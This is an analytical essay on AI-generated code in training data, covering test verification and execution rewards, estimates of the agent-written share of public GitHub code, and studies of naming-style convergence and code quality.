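A test adds the most information when someone other than the solution's author writes it. *rStar-Coder* (2025) started with 37,754 contest problems designed by experts, each with at least one reference solution. Developers who generate new problems start without a reference solution, so they need another way to determine the correct output.

*CodeScaler* (2026) describes KodCode as a data set in which GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests. Running the tests on the solutions catches any mistake that appears in only one of them. But if GPT-4o makes the same mistake in both, such as misinterpreting "1.5h" in the same way, the incorrect solution passes.

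Voting among several solutions is more reliable. QwQ-32B wrote 16 solutions to each of rStar-Coder's generated problems, and the developers ran them on at least 50 inputs and compared the results. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) keeps a generated input only if a large majority of reference solutions give the same output. Voting works well when the solutions make different mistakes. But if 80% of them misread "1.5h" as five hours, five hours becomes the official answer, and the test rejects every correct parser.

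*X-Coder* (2026) reports that its voting method labelled 94.7% of outputs correctly on a set of existing contest problems. If the errors were independent, only 58% of problems with ten tests would have every output labelled correctly (0.947^10 ≈ 0.58). A developer who required every test to pass would then reject correct solutions to the other 42%. Errors probably cluster in certain problems, which would make more of the test sets fully correct.

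To catch such errors, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) ran generated solutions against reference tests and generated tests against solutions known to be correct. This removed broken programs, wrong tests, and problems whose descriptions contradicted their own examples.

### Execution as a reward

Developers can also use test results to train a model directly, through reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for one problem, and the developer runs them in an isolated environment called a sandbox. In the simplest version, a program that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. Training then makes the model more likely to write the programs that scored above the average for that problem and less likely to write those that scored below it.

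Suppose the model writes eight duration parsers and two of them handle "1.5h". The average reward is 0.25, so the two correct parsers get a training signal of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At least one of eight attempts succeeds 83% of the time when the success rate is 20%, but only 8% of the time when it is 1%, so developers need difficult problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

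Many developers also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. If R is the reward and w is the weight of the usual penalty, the ideal result of training is

new p(c | x) = p(c | x) · exp(R/w) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This has the same form as the review filter in the previous section, with exp(R/w) in place of the probability of acceptance. At w = 0.5, a passing program gains a factor of about 7.4 over a failing one, which raises the share of correct parsers from 20% to 65%.

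Test quality matters even more in reinforcement learning than in a fixed data set, because the model keeps adapting to whatever passes the tests. *CodeScaler* therefore limits its reinforcement-learning data to problems with at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them.

For coding agents, the task is usually a change to a whole repository. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes several ways to produce such tasks in bulk. SWE-smith automatically inserts bugs into existing projects. In Self-Play SWE-RL, a model learns by inserting bugs and repairing them, without human labels. The projects still provide working programs that the model didn't write.

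Records of agents working in executable environments can also serve as ordinary training text. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a new model on records of a larger Qwen model working through generated tasks with six agent programs. Performance on two benchmarks of real software problems improved steadily as the developers added more of this data.

Generated code doesn't always have to pass strict tests to be useful for training. *SERA* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent by ordinary fine-tuning on what it calls soft-verified data, for about $2,000. Some models specialized to a single codebase matched or exceeded the teacher model that generated their training data.

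### Why the models keep improving

Running a program provides information that a model can't get by judging its own output. Python's rules determine what `parse_duration("1.5h")` returns, whatever the model predicted. Each test result provides about 0.72 bits of information about which programs to prefer if 20% of the model's programs pass, but only 0.08 bits if 99% pass. A model that filters its own programs and approves them all equally adds no information, as in Song and colleagues' theorem.

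Gupta and colleagues also turned the results of execution into training text. They had a model insert commands into 4 million files to record branches taken, loop steps and the values of variables. They ran each program three times and discarded about 75% because the records were missing or inconsistent. After training on 10 billion tokens of this data, a model scored 13.6 out of 100 for overlap between its predicted records and the actual ones. A model trained on ten times as much original code scored 0.4. Little of this information is explicit in a source file, so a model trained only on repositories has to infer it.

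Choosing which tasks to generate also adds information. A model builder can generate a thousand exercises on decimal durations if a model handles them badly, whereas a repository contains code that somebody needed. That choice, the test results and a stronger teacher model all come from outside the model in training. The recursive experiments had much less outside information, which explains why their results differ.

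Learning from a stronger model can bring smaller models closer to the best ones, but it can't explain how the best ones improve. Their progress more plausibly comes from tests and new tasks, along with greater size and more computation. These studies show that generated code can help, but not how much of the overall improvement it accounts for, because none of them separates the causes at the scale of the leading models.

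Developers who select, rewrite and test their training code can build better models even as public code gets worse, particularly if they have kept older code. Rising benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that GitHub is still as good a source of training data as it was.

### What passing tests leaves out

Wrong programs can pass the tests even on carefully built benchmarks. The final SwallowCode model solved 54.0% of HumanEval problems under the original tests, but only 48.1% with the additional tests of HumanEval+. About one in nine of the solutions that passed the original tests was therefore wrong. If a developer had used those tests as a reward, training would have reinforced the wrong solutions too.

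Other faults don't affect the output that a typical test checks. A function that builds a database query by pasting in a user's text can return the right rows in every test and still let an attacker read the whole database. Code can also pass its tests when it is hard to read or duplicates a function elsewhere in the project. Developers can add security scanners and style checks, but good design depends on how a program will change later, and tests can't measure that during training.

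Running millions of programs requires sandboxes and installed dependencies, so some researchers replace execution with a model that predicts the outcome. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* gives SWE-World as an example, and *CodeScaler* is about training with reward models, which score programs. This takes fewer resources than execution but has the same weakness as AI review, because the result is still a model's guess.

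Generated explanations introduce their own errors. The Qwen developers had a model write questions and answers based on web pages and let it skip poor ones, but it sometimes invented references or web addresses.

### What developers disclose

Open projects show most clearly how model builders treat model-written code on GitHub. Hugging Face's filters for The Stack v3 don't target model-written code, and *UltraData-Code* calls its repository files "natural code", although the downloads ran until October 2025.

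Closed developers disclose that they generate training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that the company uses synthetic data, and *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that it does so "increasingly" in some training processes. The latter's examples are prompts, multilingual text and other material made with OpenAI's own models. These statements don't cover a function that a programmer accepted from ChatGPT and published on GitHub.

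The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The summaries were often unclear about synthetic data, even though the official template has fields for it. A summary can also cover several models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model and all its later releases, so outsiders can't use it to see how the data change from one release to the next.

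No closed developer appears to have disclosed whether it removes model-written code from its GitHub data, how it would recognize such code, or how much of the data it believes models wrote. Some may filter it without saying so, and others may see no reason to if it passes the same tests as other code.

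## How much public code is written with models

Without disclosure from closed developers, outsiders have to estimate the amount of model-written code from activity on GitHub. Published figures range from about 7% to 76%, mostly because one study counts pull requests while others count commits, projects or functions.

### GitHub's own count

The highest figure for pull requests, the 40% mentioned at the start, comes from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity on its platform. The share had been 17% in March 2026. In September agents drafted 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. According to EconoTimes, GitHub links the rise to better models, more agent tools and the growth of cloud execution, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

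In *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, Rojas (2026) adds that GitHub counts only agents it can detect and treats the result as a minimum. The figure also doesn't measure what share of lines of code agents wrote or how much of their drafts people later changed.

Comparing the two months suggests that GitHub fails to detect many pull requests opened by agents. If the 110 million it detected in September were at least 40% of all pull requests, the total that month was at most 275 million. The March figures imply a total of about 108 million. Pull requests without a detected agent therefore rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. People may have opened more pull requests themselves, but undetected agents probably account for part of the rise.

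GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, but neither EconoTimes nor Rojas says whether the 40% does. It very likely does, given the number of pull requests involved. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), part of an index of coding agents on public GitHub, shows about 2.1 million agent-marked pull requests in the week to 25 October, or roughly 9 million a month. If all of GitHub's 110 million monthly agent pull requests were public, there would be eleven unmarked ones for every marked one.

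*GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, from It's FOSS, reports that 81.5% of contributions on GitHub are private. If agent pull requests followed the same split, about 20 million of September's 110 million would have been public. The 40% is best read as a figure for the whole platform, and the share in public repositories could be higher or lower.

### Counting visible marks

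Outsiders can count public pull requests and commits that carry a visible sign of an agent. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (December 2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests and found that 17.8% were marked by an agent, nearly always Claude Code. Dependency bots, which are older programs that update libraries automatically, opened another 7.4%.

The same report gives 30.1% for October across 32 programming languages, and the *Agent Trends* page gives 32.5% for a sample up to 27 September. The gap is too large to be chance, because random sampling error with 1,990 pull requests is only about two percentage points. It seems more likely to come from a difference in population, since the October count leaves out repositories in other languages, and presumably those with no programming language, where agents may be less common. The timing of the December sample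 seems a less likely cause. That sample came from two short windows, one on a Sunday, but a count for the whole of the following day found Claude Code's mark on 17.5% of public pull requests.

The index can also start to miss an agent's pull requests. Its weekly count for Google's agent Jules fell from about 27,000 pull requests in late October to 9 in late November, and its count for GitHub's Copilot agent fell from about 13,000 to 170. Two products are unlikely to have lost almost all their use in the same month, so the detection method probably stopped working. Together they made up only 2% of marked pull requests, but the same failure for Claude Code would have removed most of the total.

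Marks of agent use were rarer in long-established software, at least in the spring of 2026. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at about a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical. Agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in these repositories in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026.

The share of commits is even smaller. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code, a research archive that covers more than 180 million repositories. In the 315,426 projects with at least one agent-marked commit, such commits rose from 1.6% of commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, leaving out conventional bots. The share of all public commits must have been lower, because these figures exclude projects with no agent-marked commits. Robbes and colleagues compared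 about 456,000 AI-assisted commits with 9.4 million human ones, made from January 2025 to February 2026 in projects with both agent files and agent-marked commits. The AI-assisted share in their data is similar, at 4.6%.

Khosravani and Mockus also show how much a single search can miss. They found 28,154 commits by late 2025 when they searched for Claude Code's own account, and 850,157 when they also searched commit messages. Comparing their results with a separate census of pull requests, they found 814,522 pull requests but only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, and 5,137 pull requests by Claude Code. A study that counts only pull requests or only commits can therefore miss nearly all the work of a major agent.

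Some of these gaps arise because certain ways of merging a pull request erase the agent's mark, and others because projects don't want one. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that rules on commit messages forbid crediting an AI about twice as often as they require it.

### Counting projects that use agents

Robbes and colleagues counted projects instead, searching 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of 63 agents on 21 February 2026. The sample excluded forks and included only recently active projects with at least ten stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, so it represents established software better than it represents GitHub as a whole.

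The researchers found that 15,467 projects, or 12.1%, had either a file that configures or guides an agent or a Git rule to ignore such a file. Another 12,951 had neither but did have agent-marked commits or pull requests, bringing the total to 22.2%. When the researchers checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, they found only nine clear mistakes, so the method's main weakness is the agent use it misses.

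To estimate how many it misses, they used the overlap between the two kinds of trace. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had matching commits. (Khosravani and Mockus found almost the same proportion, 63.6%, for projects with Claude files.) If the search for commits also finds 61% of the adopters without files, the real number of those is

12,951 / 0.61 ≈ 21,220,

and the total rises to 28.7%.

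Ecologists use this calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what fraction of a second catch has marks. It works only if catching a fish once doesn't change the chance of catching it again. That assumption is doubtful for coding agents, because heavy users probably leave both kinds of trace and secretive users leave neither. The true number would then be above 28.7%, which Robbes and colleagues call their high estimate. Files from people who set up an agent but never used it would inflate the estimate.

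By the end of May, their estimate for this sample had risen to between 31.6% and 38.2%. Zarzycki counted only guidance files, which in October 2026 appeared in 26.3% of 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%.

A project counts as an adopter whether an agent wrote one commit or all of them. In February, about a third of the projects with agent files had no agent-marked commits, while 19% had agent marks on more than a fifth of their commits. Among projects with any agent-marked commits, the median share was about 8%. If all projects were equally active, and a quarter of them used agents for 8% of their commits, only 2% of all commits would be agent-marked.

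New projects use agents far more than older ones. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025. By April 2026, between 71.8% and 76.2% of them used agents, compared with 26.5% to 32.9% of the older projects. The new sample probably exaggerates the difference, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. To qualify, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is much easier with agents.

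Robbes and colleagues also found signs of hidden agent work in the new projects. The median commit without an agent mark added 29 lines there, compared with 10 in older projects. They think people are unlikely to have tripled the size of their commits, so they suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked commits.

In the older projects, a quarter of unmarked commits added more than 42 lines. In the new projects, half of the agent-marked commits did, and so did roughly 43% of the unmarked ones, if we interpolate between the published quartiles. If those unmarked commits are a mixture of human commits like those in the older projects and agent commits like the marked ones, agents must have written about 70% of them. But young projects have more code to add, with or without agents. Comparing the new projects with the first months of projects from before 2024 would help separate the effect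 of agents from the effect of project age.

### Judging the code itself

None of these methods can detect a completion that a programmer accepted or a function pasted from a chatbot. A classifier might, because it works from the code itself and doesn't need a mark. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to estimate that models wrote 30.1% of US developers' Python functions by December 2024. Its estimates for other countries ranged from 24.3% in Germany to 11.7% in China.

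Training the detector required examples of both human and AI code. The human examples were about 4,000 Python functions. They came from 2018 GitHub code, which predates capable code models, and from two later collections of hand-written exercises. To produce matching AI examples, one model described each function in English and a second model wrote a new function from the description. The second model wasn't given the original, so it couldn't copy its style directly.

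Daniotti and colleagues then trained GraphCodeBERT, a model that represents code by its tokens, comments and data flow, to distinguish human-written functions from generated ones. They held back a fifth of the examples for testing. Given one function of each kind from that fifth, the classifier rated the generated one as more likely to be AI-written 96.4% of the time. This score is probably slightly too high, because they also used the held-back functions to choose the best version of the classifier.

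They applied it to 31 million functions from GitHub commits, including only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. Then they corrected for the classifier's errors. If it flags a share d of all functions, a share t of AI-written ones and a share f of human ones, the estimated AI share is

(d − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written code (t = 0.9) and 10% of human-written code (f = 0.1). If it flags 34% of all code, the estimated AI-written share is 30%. But if people's style has changed so that f is really 0.15, the true share is about 25%. Programmers who imitate models would cause this kind of overestimate. Code from models that the classifier never saw in training could lower t and make the estimate too low. The AI examples all came from OpenAI models, although programmers in 2024 also used others.

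The estimates start near zero in 2020, as they should, which suggests that the classifier didn't mistake ordinary changes in style between 2018 and 2020 for generated code. It could still have made errors later, once people had begun to read and copy generated code.

### Comparing the figures

The last column gives the likely error as an estimate of model use in the population named.

| Source | Share | Unit and population | Date | Method | Likely error |
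|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | over 40% | Pull requests, apparently public and private | September 2026 | Platform's detection of agents | Too low |
| Amplifying | 30.1% | Public pull requests in 32 languages | October 2026 | Visible marks | Too low |
| Amplifying | 17.8% | 1,990 recent public pull requests | November 2026 | Visible marks | Too low |
| AI World | 10% | Pull requests in critical open-source repositories | May 2026 | Agents named as co-authors | Too low |
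| Khosravani and Mockus | 6.7% | Commits in projects with agent-marked commits | March 2026 | Visible marks | Too low |
| Robbes and colleagues | 22.2–28.7% | 128,018 established projects | February 2026 | Files, commits and pull requests | Probably too low |
| Robbes and colleagues | 71.8–76.2% | 12,794 new projects | April 2026 | Same | Too low for these projects, too high for new projects in general |
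| Zarzycki | 26.3% | 22,854 popular repositories | October 2026 | Guidance files | Too low |
| Daniotti and colleagues | 30.1% | Python functions by US developers | December 2024 | Classifier | Unknown |

The classifier estimated that models wrote 30% of functions in 2024, while agents marked under 7% of commits in 2026. The first figure is higher partly because the classifier also counts completions and pasted code, which have no mark. It also covers only one language, in the country with the highest estimated use, and leaves out small edits to existing functions, where people may rely on models less.

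The dates of the estimates also matter because use grew so fast. GitHub's agent share more than doubled between March and September, so a February estimate for projects and an October estimate for pull requests would differ even with the same method.

### From pull requests to a training set

None of these figures is λ, the generated share of a training set, because several things change the proportion of generated code after the pull request and before the final data.

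Agents add more code per commit than people do. Robbes and colleagues found a median of 31 added lines for AI-assisted commits and 11 for human ones. In a sample of 790 Claude Code commits, the median was 70 added lines, but the mean was 3,743, and one commit added 1.6 million. Commits of that size probably consist mostly of data or copied libraries, which filters often remove.

Forks and throwaway repositories inflate counts of activity more than they inflate a training set. Deduplication removes most of a fork's contents, and a crawler that requires ten stars, like the one for *daVinci-LLM*, skips throwaway repositories that nobody else noticed. The Stack v3 has no minimum number of stars, so it would collect them.

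However, star filters don't reliably lower λ. Zarzycki found guidance files in 23.2% of repositories in the lowest star tier, and the share rose with popularity. Quality filters may even favour model-written code, which tends to be tidy.

Old code has the largest effect on how much of a training set is model-generated. The Stack v3's snapshot dates from August 2025, before most of the growth in agent use, and much of its code is far older. Any generated code in it probably comes largely from unmarked completions and chatbots, so the agent share of pull requests in late 2026 is almost useless for estimating how much there is.

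An invented example combines these effects. Let p be the agent share of public pull requests. Let m be how often agents' pull requests are successful compared with other people's, s how many lines they add by comparison, and k how likely those lines are to survive the filters by comparison. The agent-written share n of new code in the training set is then given by

n / (1 − n) = p / (1 − p) · m · s · k.

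If new code makes up a share w of the training set, and a share g of the older code is generated, then

λ = w·n + (1 − w)·g.

| Stage | Assumption | Generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests | p = 0.30 | 30% |
| Merged pull requests | Agents' are 0.9 times as likely to succeed (m) | 28% |
| Added lines | Agents add three times as many (s) | 54% |
| New code after filtering | Agents' lines are half as likely to survive (k) | 37% |
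| Whole training set | A quarter is new (w = 0.25), and 8% of the rest is generated (g = 0.08) | 15% |

Here a pull-request share of 30% becomes a λ of 15%. If the filters made agents' lines twice as likely to survive, 70% of the new code would be generated and λ would be 23%. A developer who trained only on new code would have a λ of 37% with the original filters and 70% with the changed ones. If only a tenth of the training set were new and 2% of the older code were generated, λ would be about 5%.

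The calculation also leaves out model-written lines in pull requests that people opened. If models wrote a quarter of the remaining new lines, λ in the main example would rise from 15% to 19%. Code that people commit without a pull request and any code the developer generates on purpose would need separate estimates.

The strength of the feedback loop depends heavily on where λ falls in this range. If each new model shifts a trait by c, as assumed earlier, the training set settles at an offset of 0.18c when λ is 15%, but at 2.3c when λ is 70%. Both values of λ are compatible with the same 30% of pull requests.

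Researchers could measure part of λ directly. They could sample random lines from a finished training set, use the stored commit identifiers to find the commit that last changed each line, and check whether that commit has an agent mark. The share of lines with a mark would be a minimum for λ that already reflects deduplication, filtering and old code. A classifier applied to the same lines could add an estimate for completions and pasted code, though changes in human style would make that estimate uncertain.

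## What has changed in the style and structure of public code

A shift in the average style of code, a loss of variety and a change in quality are separate findings. For example, if many programmers start giving their functions longer names, the average name gets longer, but the names may vary as much as before, and the functions work exactly as well. The evidence is strongest for a shift in the average and weaker for a loss of variety. Studies contradict one another on quality.

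### Longer names and more underscores

*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the names in about a million Python, C and C++ files by format. The files come from 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to papers on the preprint server arXiv, dated from early 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. Python's style guide recommends snake_case for function names, with lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `parse_duration`. The share of Python function names in this format rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper weights every repository equally, so a few huge projects can't account for the rise.

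The study tested whether models push names in this direction by comparing six models' solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces with solutions that people had submitted before 2020. The models used snake_case more often and chose longer function names. Most also avoided single-letter variable names and variable names ending in a digit, both of which became rarer on GitHub.

This match is suggestive, but contest programmers write in a hurry, and almost any careful code would have longer names than theirs. Few naming patterns in C and C++ showed a clear trend. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some trends began before the models, though they think models probably sped them up. For example, if snake_case had already been gaining half a point per quarter, it would have gained five of the nine points without the models.

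Models change style much less when they revise existing code than when they write from a description. Xu and colleagues compared the words in each human solution with those in the models' versions, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. In Python, GPT-4.1 scored 0.25 when it worked from the problem description alone and 0.50 when it revised the human solution. For Llama 4 Maverick, the scores were 0.23 and 0.85. An agent should therefore shift the corpus more by writing a new project from scratch than by editing the same number of lines in an old one.

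Part of the rise in snake_case may come from longer names rather than a change of convention, since a one-word name such as `parse` has no underscore. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compares repositories created in September 2025 whose commit messages mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek with repositories whose messages didn't. In the first group, Python function names averaged 16.0 characters and 80.2% were in snake_case, compared with 13.7 characters and 73.2% in the second. Names that mix upper and lower case, such as `parseDuration`, made up no more than 3% in either group. A switch of format can therefore account for at most three of the seven points, and most of the rest must come from names with more words.

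The direction of the difference also depended on the language. In Java, where mixed case is the norm, 85.6% of function names in the first group used it, compared with 77.8% in the second. Models seem to reinforce whatever is already usual in a language, as we would expect from programs that learned by predicting common code.

None of this shows that people write differently when they work without a model. If people kept using snake_case for 40.7% of function names and models used it for 80%, the overall share would reach 49.8% once models wrote 23% of functions. A 23% share is plausible, given that Daniotti and colleagues estimated 30% for US developers in late 2024. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may be adopting the models' style, but they didn't separate human code from generated code, so added model code could explain the whole rise.

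### The vocabulary of pull requests

Pull request descriptions have changed much more. The programmer Louis Abraham sorted descriptions written since 2025 into eight groups by vocabulary. One group grew from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026, according to Abraham's project notes, which the blogger Gruber (2026) quotes. The 45% refers to pull requests attributed to people, according to a summary that the Mastodon user hrbrmstr (2026) quotes.

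Abraham used a version of k-means clustering, which assigns each description to the group whose typical word frequencies fit it best, recalculates each group's frequencies from its new members, and repeats. The algorithm had no examples of model writing, so it couldn't have formed the groups by matching descriptions to them. But the 45% isn't a detection rate, because every description has to go into one of the eight groups, and some of the 45% may be human texts that fit the other seven even less well.

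The word "spine" appeared in the titles of about 20 times as many public pull requests in the first eight months of 2026 as in all of 2025, while the total number of pull requests grew only about 1.5-fold (Wayne, 2026, *The LLMs yearn for the spines*). Wayne found no clear match between the monthly increases and the release of particular models. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* notes that many such terms, including "load-bearing", already existed in technical fields. The coding agents' style is distinctive in how often it uses these terms and how densely it combines them.

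These counts are strong evidence that the language of pull requests has changed, and models are by far the most likely reason. They are weaker evidence about the code. GitHub stores the descriptions separately from a repository's files, so a crawl like the one for The Stack v3 doesn't collect them. A programmer can also write a function by hand and have a model describe it. Still, 45% is far above the 17.8% of recent public pull requests in which Amplifying found a mark left by an agent, which supports the suspicion that many people submit agents' work under their own names.

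### Less variety between projects

A move towards the models' habits doesn't have to reduce variety. If a share p of names are in snake_case, two names drawn at random differ in this respect with probability

2p(1 − p).

The spread of a habit that models share reduces variety only once the habit is in the majority. If a share p of examples follow the habit, the probability that two chosen at random differ is 2p(1 − p). As p rose from 40.7% to 49.8% in the research repositories, this probability rose slightly, from 0.48 to its maximum of 0.50. An increase from 73.2% to 80.2%, as between Tamura and Tsugawa's two groups, would lower it from 0.39 to 0.32.

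To measure variety directly, Tamura and Tsugawa calculated nine features, such as average length and the share of one-word names, separately for functions, parameters and variables in about 1.1 million repositories in six languages. This gave 27 numbers for each repository. They then grouped the repositories by language and by the quarter in which they were created, and calculated the average distance between all pairs in each group. For Python, this distance fell about 20%, from 1.389 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025.

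The latest groups were also less varied in JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust. Variety in JavaScript had already declined once before the models and then recovered, while TypeScript had grown more varied for years before its sharp fall. These earlier swings make it harder to attribute the recent declines to models, although a fall in all six languages at about the same time would be an unusual coincidence.

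How much model-written code a 20% fall would require depends on the models' naming style. If all model-written repositories shared one style, and it was as far from a typical human project as two human projects are from each other, the average distance would fall by q², where q is the share of new repositories written by models. Models would then have to write 44% of new repositories. If their shared style instead lay in the middle of the human range, about 28% would be enough. The second case is closer to what Tamura and Tsugawa observed, because the repositories that mentioned models used already common patterns more often. Here too, the fall could occur without any change in how people write.

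The dates in this analysis are approximate because Tamura and Tsugawa examined each repository as it stood when they downloaded it, so older projects had more time to change. This extra time probably doesn't explain much of the decline, since about 69% of the repositories created before 2025 received their last commit within 30 days of creation.

Programmers with closer connections still tended to have more similar naming styles, even as overall variety fell. Tamura and Tsugawa linked any two people who had contributed to the same small repository, which gave a network of nine million users. In every language except Rust, repository owners one link apart generally had more similar styles than owners two links apart, who in turn were more similar than owners three links apart. Collaborators may learn habits from one another, but they also reuse the same code and work on similar projects, so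 the pattern doesn't show how much of the similarity is learned.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no convergence in 50 long-lived projects. It measured how similar the functions within each project were in 2021, 2024 and 2026. Similarity fell significantly in the 25 Java projects and didn't change significantly in the 25 Python ones.

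These results don't contradict Tamura and Tsugawa's, because separate projects can become more alike while the functions inside each one become more varied. Old code also obscures recent changes in a project's average. If a tenth of a project's functions date from after 2023, only 1% of all pairs consist of two new functions, so even if those functions were nearly identical in style, the average would barely change.

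### Similar wording, different approaches

Programs can use the same words and still solve a problem in different ways. To separate wording from approach, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so changes in the problems people choose can't explain growing similarity within it.

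Burtch began with random seeds, the numbers programmers set to make a program's random choices the same on every run. The value rarely matters, but many programmers choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once, and the share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a month. At that rate it would have reached about 55% by May 2026, but it reached 91.9%.

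Burtch measured the distance between whole submissions in two ways. One compares their literal wording, giving more weight to rare terms. The other uses a model built for code search, which places programs with a similar purpose and method close together. In a test on artificial programs, the first measure grouped programs by naming convention and the second grouped them by method. The wording of submissions became more alike after ChatGPT's release, with average distance falling by 0.0017 a month from a starting value of 0.78. Burtch found no significant change in how similar their methods were.

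On this measure, the evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the monthly change in approach (−0.0021 to 0.0006) includes a decline as fast as the one in wording. A second measure, which estimates how many independent directions the submissions in a contest spread across, is more convincing because it rules out a decline in approach like the one in wording.

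Variable names, argument names, and the code that loads data and draws charts converged the most. The calls that select a learning algorithm didn't converge. Burtch attributes this difference to what people leave to the model. A contestant who asks for a particular algorithm probably doesn't specify a seed or a variable name, so the model supplies its usual one. If this is right, the variety of approaches may not last, because a programmer who tells an agent only to fix the duration bug leaves the approach to the agent as well. Kaggle also gives contestants a reason to try different methods, since it rewards them for beating the others, and most programmers on GitHub have no such incentive.

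### Duplication, complexity and repairs

Studies of code quality mostly compare code that models helped write with code that people wrote. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments that credit a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment referred to. They matched 36,855 functions and similar units with code of about the same size from the same repository, written before the repository's first sign of AI use.

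Across 77 measures, including the number of branches and the depth of nesting, most differences between the AI and human code were small or absent. The AI code had more comments. A security scanner raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines for the AI code and 13.6 for the human code, but the rate of high-risk alerts was practically the same. About 14% of the lines in the AI code were duplicates, compared with 28% in the human code.

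*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents' pull requests repeat existing code more than people's do. The study examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, and compared every new function with the functions already there. A pull request's redundancy score was the highest similarity found for any of its new functions. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's averaged 0.15.

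Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of repetition. Suppose an agent overlooks an existing function, `parse_duration`, and writes `to_seconds`, which does the same job with different code. A tool that looks for repeated text, like the one Mao and colleagues used, would miss the duplication. Huang and colleagues could detect it because they compared functions using a model that represents what code does. People more often copy and paste, which text comparison catches.

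However, Huang and colleagues' score probably exaggerates the difference if agents add more functions at a time, because the score is a maximum, which tends to rise with the number of functions. If every new function had a 10% chance of closely resembling an old one, a pull request with one function would have a 10% chance of containing a match, and one with five functions would have a 41% chance. The result also comes from a single project. It is a good reason to study reuse in more projects, but it is not enough to conclude that agents make public code more redundant.

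The evidence on later repairs is similarly divided. Mao and colleagues found that commits with AI code were smaller than human ones, but that programmers edited the files more often over the next 30 and 90 days and were slightly more likely to make fixes. Khosravani and Mockus looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug and checked who had made the previous commit. Claude Code had made it only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict, but this measure ignores any bug that an agent both introduced and repaired. The two studies also cover different uses of models. Programmers who credit ChatGPT in a comment have often pasted in a single function, while Claude Code can edit many files by itself.

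Marchezan and colleagues compared snapshots of whole projects and found fewer patterns that a code checker flags as hard to maintain in the 2026 snapshot than in earlier ones. They found no consistent change in complexity, bugs or security, but with only 25 projects per language, they could have missed a moderate effect.

Xu and colleagues report that the research repositories became more maintainable after early 2023 and that their estimated number of bugs fell. Both measures are calculated with formulas from the code itself, rather than from observed failures. The bug estimate depends only on how many operators and operands a program contains and how many of them are distinct, so a duration parser that reads "1.5h" as five hours could get the same estimate as a correct one. One version of the maintainability score also rises when there are more comments, which models often write.

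### Other possible causes

Other changes in programming could have produced the same trends. Style checkers such as pylint could explain part of the shift in names, as could a wave of beginners who learned from the same few tutorials, or a growing number of similar projects, such as small programs built around a chatbot. Automatic formatters have also become popular, but they can't explain the shift in names because they rearrange spaces and line breaks and don't rename functions.

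Comparing projects that use models with projects that don't can rule out some of these causes, but people choose whether to use a model and whether to disclose it. Tamura and Tsugawa found mentions of models in only 4.0% of the new Python repositories. Owners who disclose their use may also take more care over names, which would exaggerate the effect of models. Undisclosed use in the comparison group would hide part of that effect. Some of the mentions may refer to a program that calls ChatGPT rather than one that ChatGPT helped write.

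Restricting a study to well-established projects doesn't solve this problem. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers 6,699 repositories with at least 100 stars and at least one confirmed AI-authored commit, so it leaves out projects whose contributors hide their use of agents.

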